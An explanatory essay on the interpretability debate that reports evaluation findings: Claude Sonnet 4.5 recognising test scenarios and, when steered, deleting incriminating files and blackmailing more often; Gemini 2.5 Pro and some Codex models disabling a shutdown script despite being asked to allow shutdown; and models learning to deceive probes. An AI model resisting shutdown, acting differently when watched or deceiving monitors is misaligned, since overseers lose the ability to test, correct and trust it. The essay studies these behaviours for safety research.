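Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as usefulness. In one, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it. Researchers can also test a prediction. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make it stop refusing. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that objective tasks help researchers find true insights, because it is very easy to fool oneself, and that a well-chosen goal makes those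 insights useful. Someone who wants to understand networks for its own sake still needs objective tasks, even without a practical goal.

### Why reconstruction scores misled the team

The team changed its mind largely because of its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024, it judged new SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great success but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

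The average error is also a poor guide to which concepts an SAE has missed. Suppose an auditor cares about a concept that is active in one text in 1,000 and accounts for 5% of the squared length of the activations in those texts. Missing this concept completely would add only about 0.005 percentage points to the SAE's average error.

Google DeepMind says it learned far more from practical tests, such as its attempt to detect harmful requests with SAE probes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) links this problem to the one Locatello and colleagues had in trying to identify disentangled representations without labels. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them.

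### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example of good pragmatic work comes from another company, Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that offered it a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that it misbehaved in none of them. But in over 80% of its responses, the model wrote that the scenario seemed to be a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to ordinary use. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that the low rates of deception it measured were partly due to the model's awareness of the tests.

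Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE latent directions with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the researchers subtracted the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from its activations on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction and repeated the scenarios. They also tried some of the directions on two other tests.

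| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind describes the result as revealing a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. That is close to the highest rate for any direction, and most gave between 0% and 5%. Choosing the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate an effect. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios without steering. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the steered model never exceeded this rate, but with only 100 scenarios, 8 or 9 misaligned actions are too close to 11 to tell the two models apart.

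Steering might also have made the model behave badly for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic checked this by steering with ten random SAE latents. None produced misaligned actions, so the effect probably wasn't just damage from strong steering. Some of the chosen directions could still have represented ethical behaviour as well as awareness of tests. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model's behaviour in some tests depended partly on recognising them, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often the model would misbehave in real use.

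Google DeepMind emphasises how little understanding the researchers needed. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it despite all the work that had gone into them. SAEs did slightly better in Anthropic's results than this suggests. When another AI model led Sonnet 4.5 through longer scenarios, at least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from the prompts about fictional and real scenarios, and the other was an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content. The researchers had noticed that latent because it became more active on such scenarios during training, so this was partly a success for unplanned discovery.

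### The model that resisted shutdown

In Google DeepMind's other main case, the researchers didn't have to look inside the network. A model solving maths problems on a computer was warned in its instructions that the computer would shut down when it requested the next problem, before it had finished them all. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when the instructions included the words "please let us shut you down".

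Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown looked like self-preservation. But when the researchers read the reasoning it had written before acting, the model seemed merely confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. The researchers saw no need for a more elaborate investigation.

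The new prompt was a sensible test of the explanation, but a model that preferred to keep running and still obeyed clear orders would have passed it too. The explanation also may not apply to other models. According to Google DeepMind, another research group, Palisade, found that some Codex models still resisted occasionally after the same clarification. Google DeepMind couldn't study those models properly because it had no access to them.

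### The ambitious programme

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by making it print a few values. Each experiment reveals a little, and the programmer may combine the results into a misleading picture. A proper debugger lets the programmer inspect the program directly, and often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour. Gemini's compliance with the clearer prompt is a small example, and a model that behaves well only to avoid detection would be a more serious one.

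He also wants knowledge that will outlast today's models, since more advanced AI will probably be very different. A safety method that developers know only to have worked so far could fail without warning, but knowing why it works gives them a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao agrees with Google DeepMind that researchers need feedback, but he thinks the ambitious programme can provide it. One of his tests starts with written explanations of when each part of a network becomes active. Researchers use the explanations to predict the activations, replace the real values with the predictions, and measure how much worse the network performs. Another test checks circuits, which are small sets of parts that supposedly carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Existing methods score zero on the strictest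 tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained more than 1,500. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in new models they had trained to be easier to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao expects they could extend the method to existing models, though it can't scale to the largest ones. He hopes a fully readable version of GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, would teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2.

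A small circuit can also be misleading. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that several circuits can usually produce the same outputs, so finding one that works doesn't show it is the only explanation. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers disable a part, so it is hard to measure what that part was doing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as useful models for prediction and control instead of seeking the one true algorithm inside a network.

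One reader of Gao's post objects that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail. Answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure in the network that could make the answer wrong. If Gao would settle for explanations that are only more reliable than today's, the reader doesn't see how his programme differs from the pragmatic one. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

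### Discoveries that nobody planned

People also object to the pragmatic programme because researchers often can't foresee the uses of an important discovery. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) illustrates this with the history of the telescope. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making extremely useful lenses for spectacles. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to build a powerful telescope and impressed the Venetian Senate by showing them distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because humans used to be our only example of rational thought, and we now have a second one that we can take apart.

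A reader replied that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to learn something about the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised his account to mention the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Galileo therefore had an important question but no practical use for the answer, so his example supports basic science better than aimless exploration. The example is also a success picked with hindsight, and we don't know how many equally curious people found nothing.

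The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and wants some of the field to pursue it. Its advice is for someone deciding what to work on given what everyone else is already doing. The team expects the field to have too much curiosity-driven work because it appeals to researchers. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on how people in the field spend their time. The team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, and its advice would become less convincing if many people followed it.

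Even the Google DeepMind team's favourite example began with curiosity. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 towards treating the group's scenarios as real use, to see what would happen, and it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. Google DeepMind thinks this works for his group because it has good judgement and is often the first to study a new model. The DeepMind team advises other researchers to explore for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they think they have learned.

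For example, in a project that the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the original model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the original model could already do this but didn't do so at the right times. They therefore let it write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

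### Actionability

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They call research actionable if its findings lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. That purpose can be safety, better performance, or helping users judge when to trust a model.

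They assess actionability by concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action works. A detailed but untested proposal for improving training would be high in concreteness and low in validation. One project that is high in both extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

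Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones, such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods. They don't expect all research to be actionable straight away, and they say they don't disagree with Bau. They say exploratory work that is low in both dimensions is necessary. In 2021, for instance, researchers proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that matches patterns to stored information. They recommended no action, but others later used the idea to develop ways to edit individual facts in a model.

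This allowance is sensible, but it limits the standard's usefulness. In 2021, the idea about memory would have received the same low ratings as exploratory work that never led to anything, so a funder could not have used the ratings to decide which to support. It can also be hard to show that a finding changed a decision. Orgad and colleagues cite the audit of Sonnet 4.5 as a concrete and validated case. But before anyone steered the model, it had written in most of its responses that it was in a test, which was reason enough to want more realistic tests.

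### What a contest with simple methods leaves out

In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that comparisons of this kind will gradually displace work aimed at understanding. Studying a network's internals takes more work than writing a prompt, but pragmatic researchers judge both by the same measure. A project that teaches us something about the model without outperforming the prompt then counts as a failure, so researchers stop doing such projects. Yogesh would rather they commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

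The post's main example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the activations led to a description, and that the describing model may add things that aren't in the activations. An auditor could find the descriptions helpful on a proxy task and still misunderstand what the other model was doing.

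Yogesh's criticism is less convincing for tools than for findings. Someone who offers a new way to steer models should have to show that it works better than a prompt, because users could write the prompt instead. For findings, Google DeepMind mainly asks for a prediction that could have failed. Researchers it supervised discovered SAE latents that seem to be active when a model recognises a person or thing it knows facts about. By steering with these latents, they could make the model invent answers when it would normally have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. This supports their interpretation even if a prompt could have had the same effect. But reviewers may find it easier to reward a higher score than a better explanation, which is the pressure Yogesh worries about.

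*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests judging understanding without such a contest, by whether evidence could refute a claim, whether other researchers can reproduce it, and whether it predicts what a model will do. The paper rates four common types of method, and none clearly meets all three standards. Probes do fairly well because their results are reproducible and they may meet the other two standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility, which fits the finding that separate training runs produce different dictionaries.

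### What could shift the balance

Simple methods may become less effective. The shutdown study was easy because Gemini wrote out its reasoning in words that people could follow, and that reasoning was apparently related to its actions. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that this is convenient but "very fragile", and that developers must avoid making the reasoning impossible to monitor. If models stopped writing out their reasoning, or wrote reasoning unrelated to their actions, researchers would have to rely more on internal analysis. That would not necessarily favour the ambitious programme, because probes and steering also work on a model's internals without requiring anyone to understand the whole network.

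A stronger reason to want deeper understanding is that if developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. Another reader of Gao's post thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become. A fuller understanding might let developers find the cause of the deception and correct it directly, though nobody has yet shown this in a large model.

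Models' ability to recognise tests has remained a problem since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 comments on being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Anyone reading a model's output can see when it says it is being tested, but detecting a model that recognises a test without saying so requires internal analysis. There was a hint of this in Sonnet 4.5, which in one scenario refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When researchers steered it away from a direction associated with testing, it deleted the files. It also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete them, so the steering may have just impaired it.

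Anthropic recommends making audits of models' internals a standard part of safety testing before release. But the four latents it studied most closely explained only a small part of why the model behaved well in some cases and badly in others. It also says that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough to predict its behaviour in the real world, so developers need more realistic tests too.

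AI systems could also take over much of the work of understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The assistant must compress the activations into a short list of concepts before answering questions, so people can inspect what its answers depend on. If this works, the assistant could learn far more about the model than any person could, and an auditor could check its answers by experiment. Such an assistant would serve many of the pragmatic programme's purposes, but it might disappoint Bau, who thinks the most important task of interpretability is to expand what people themselves understand.
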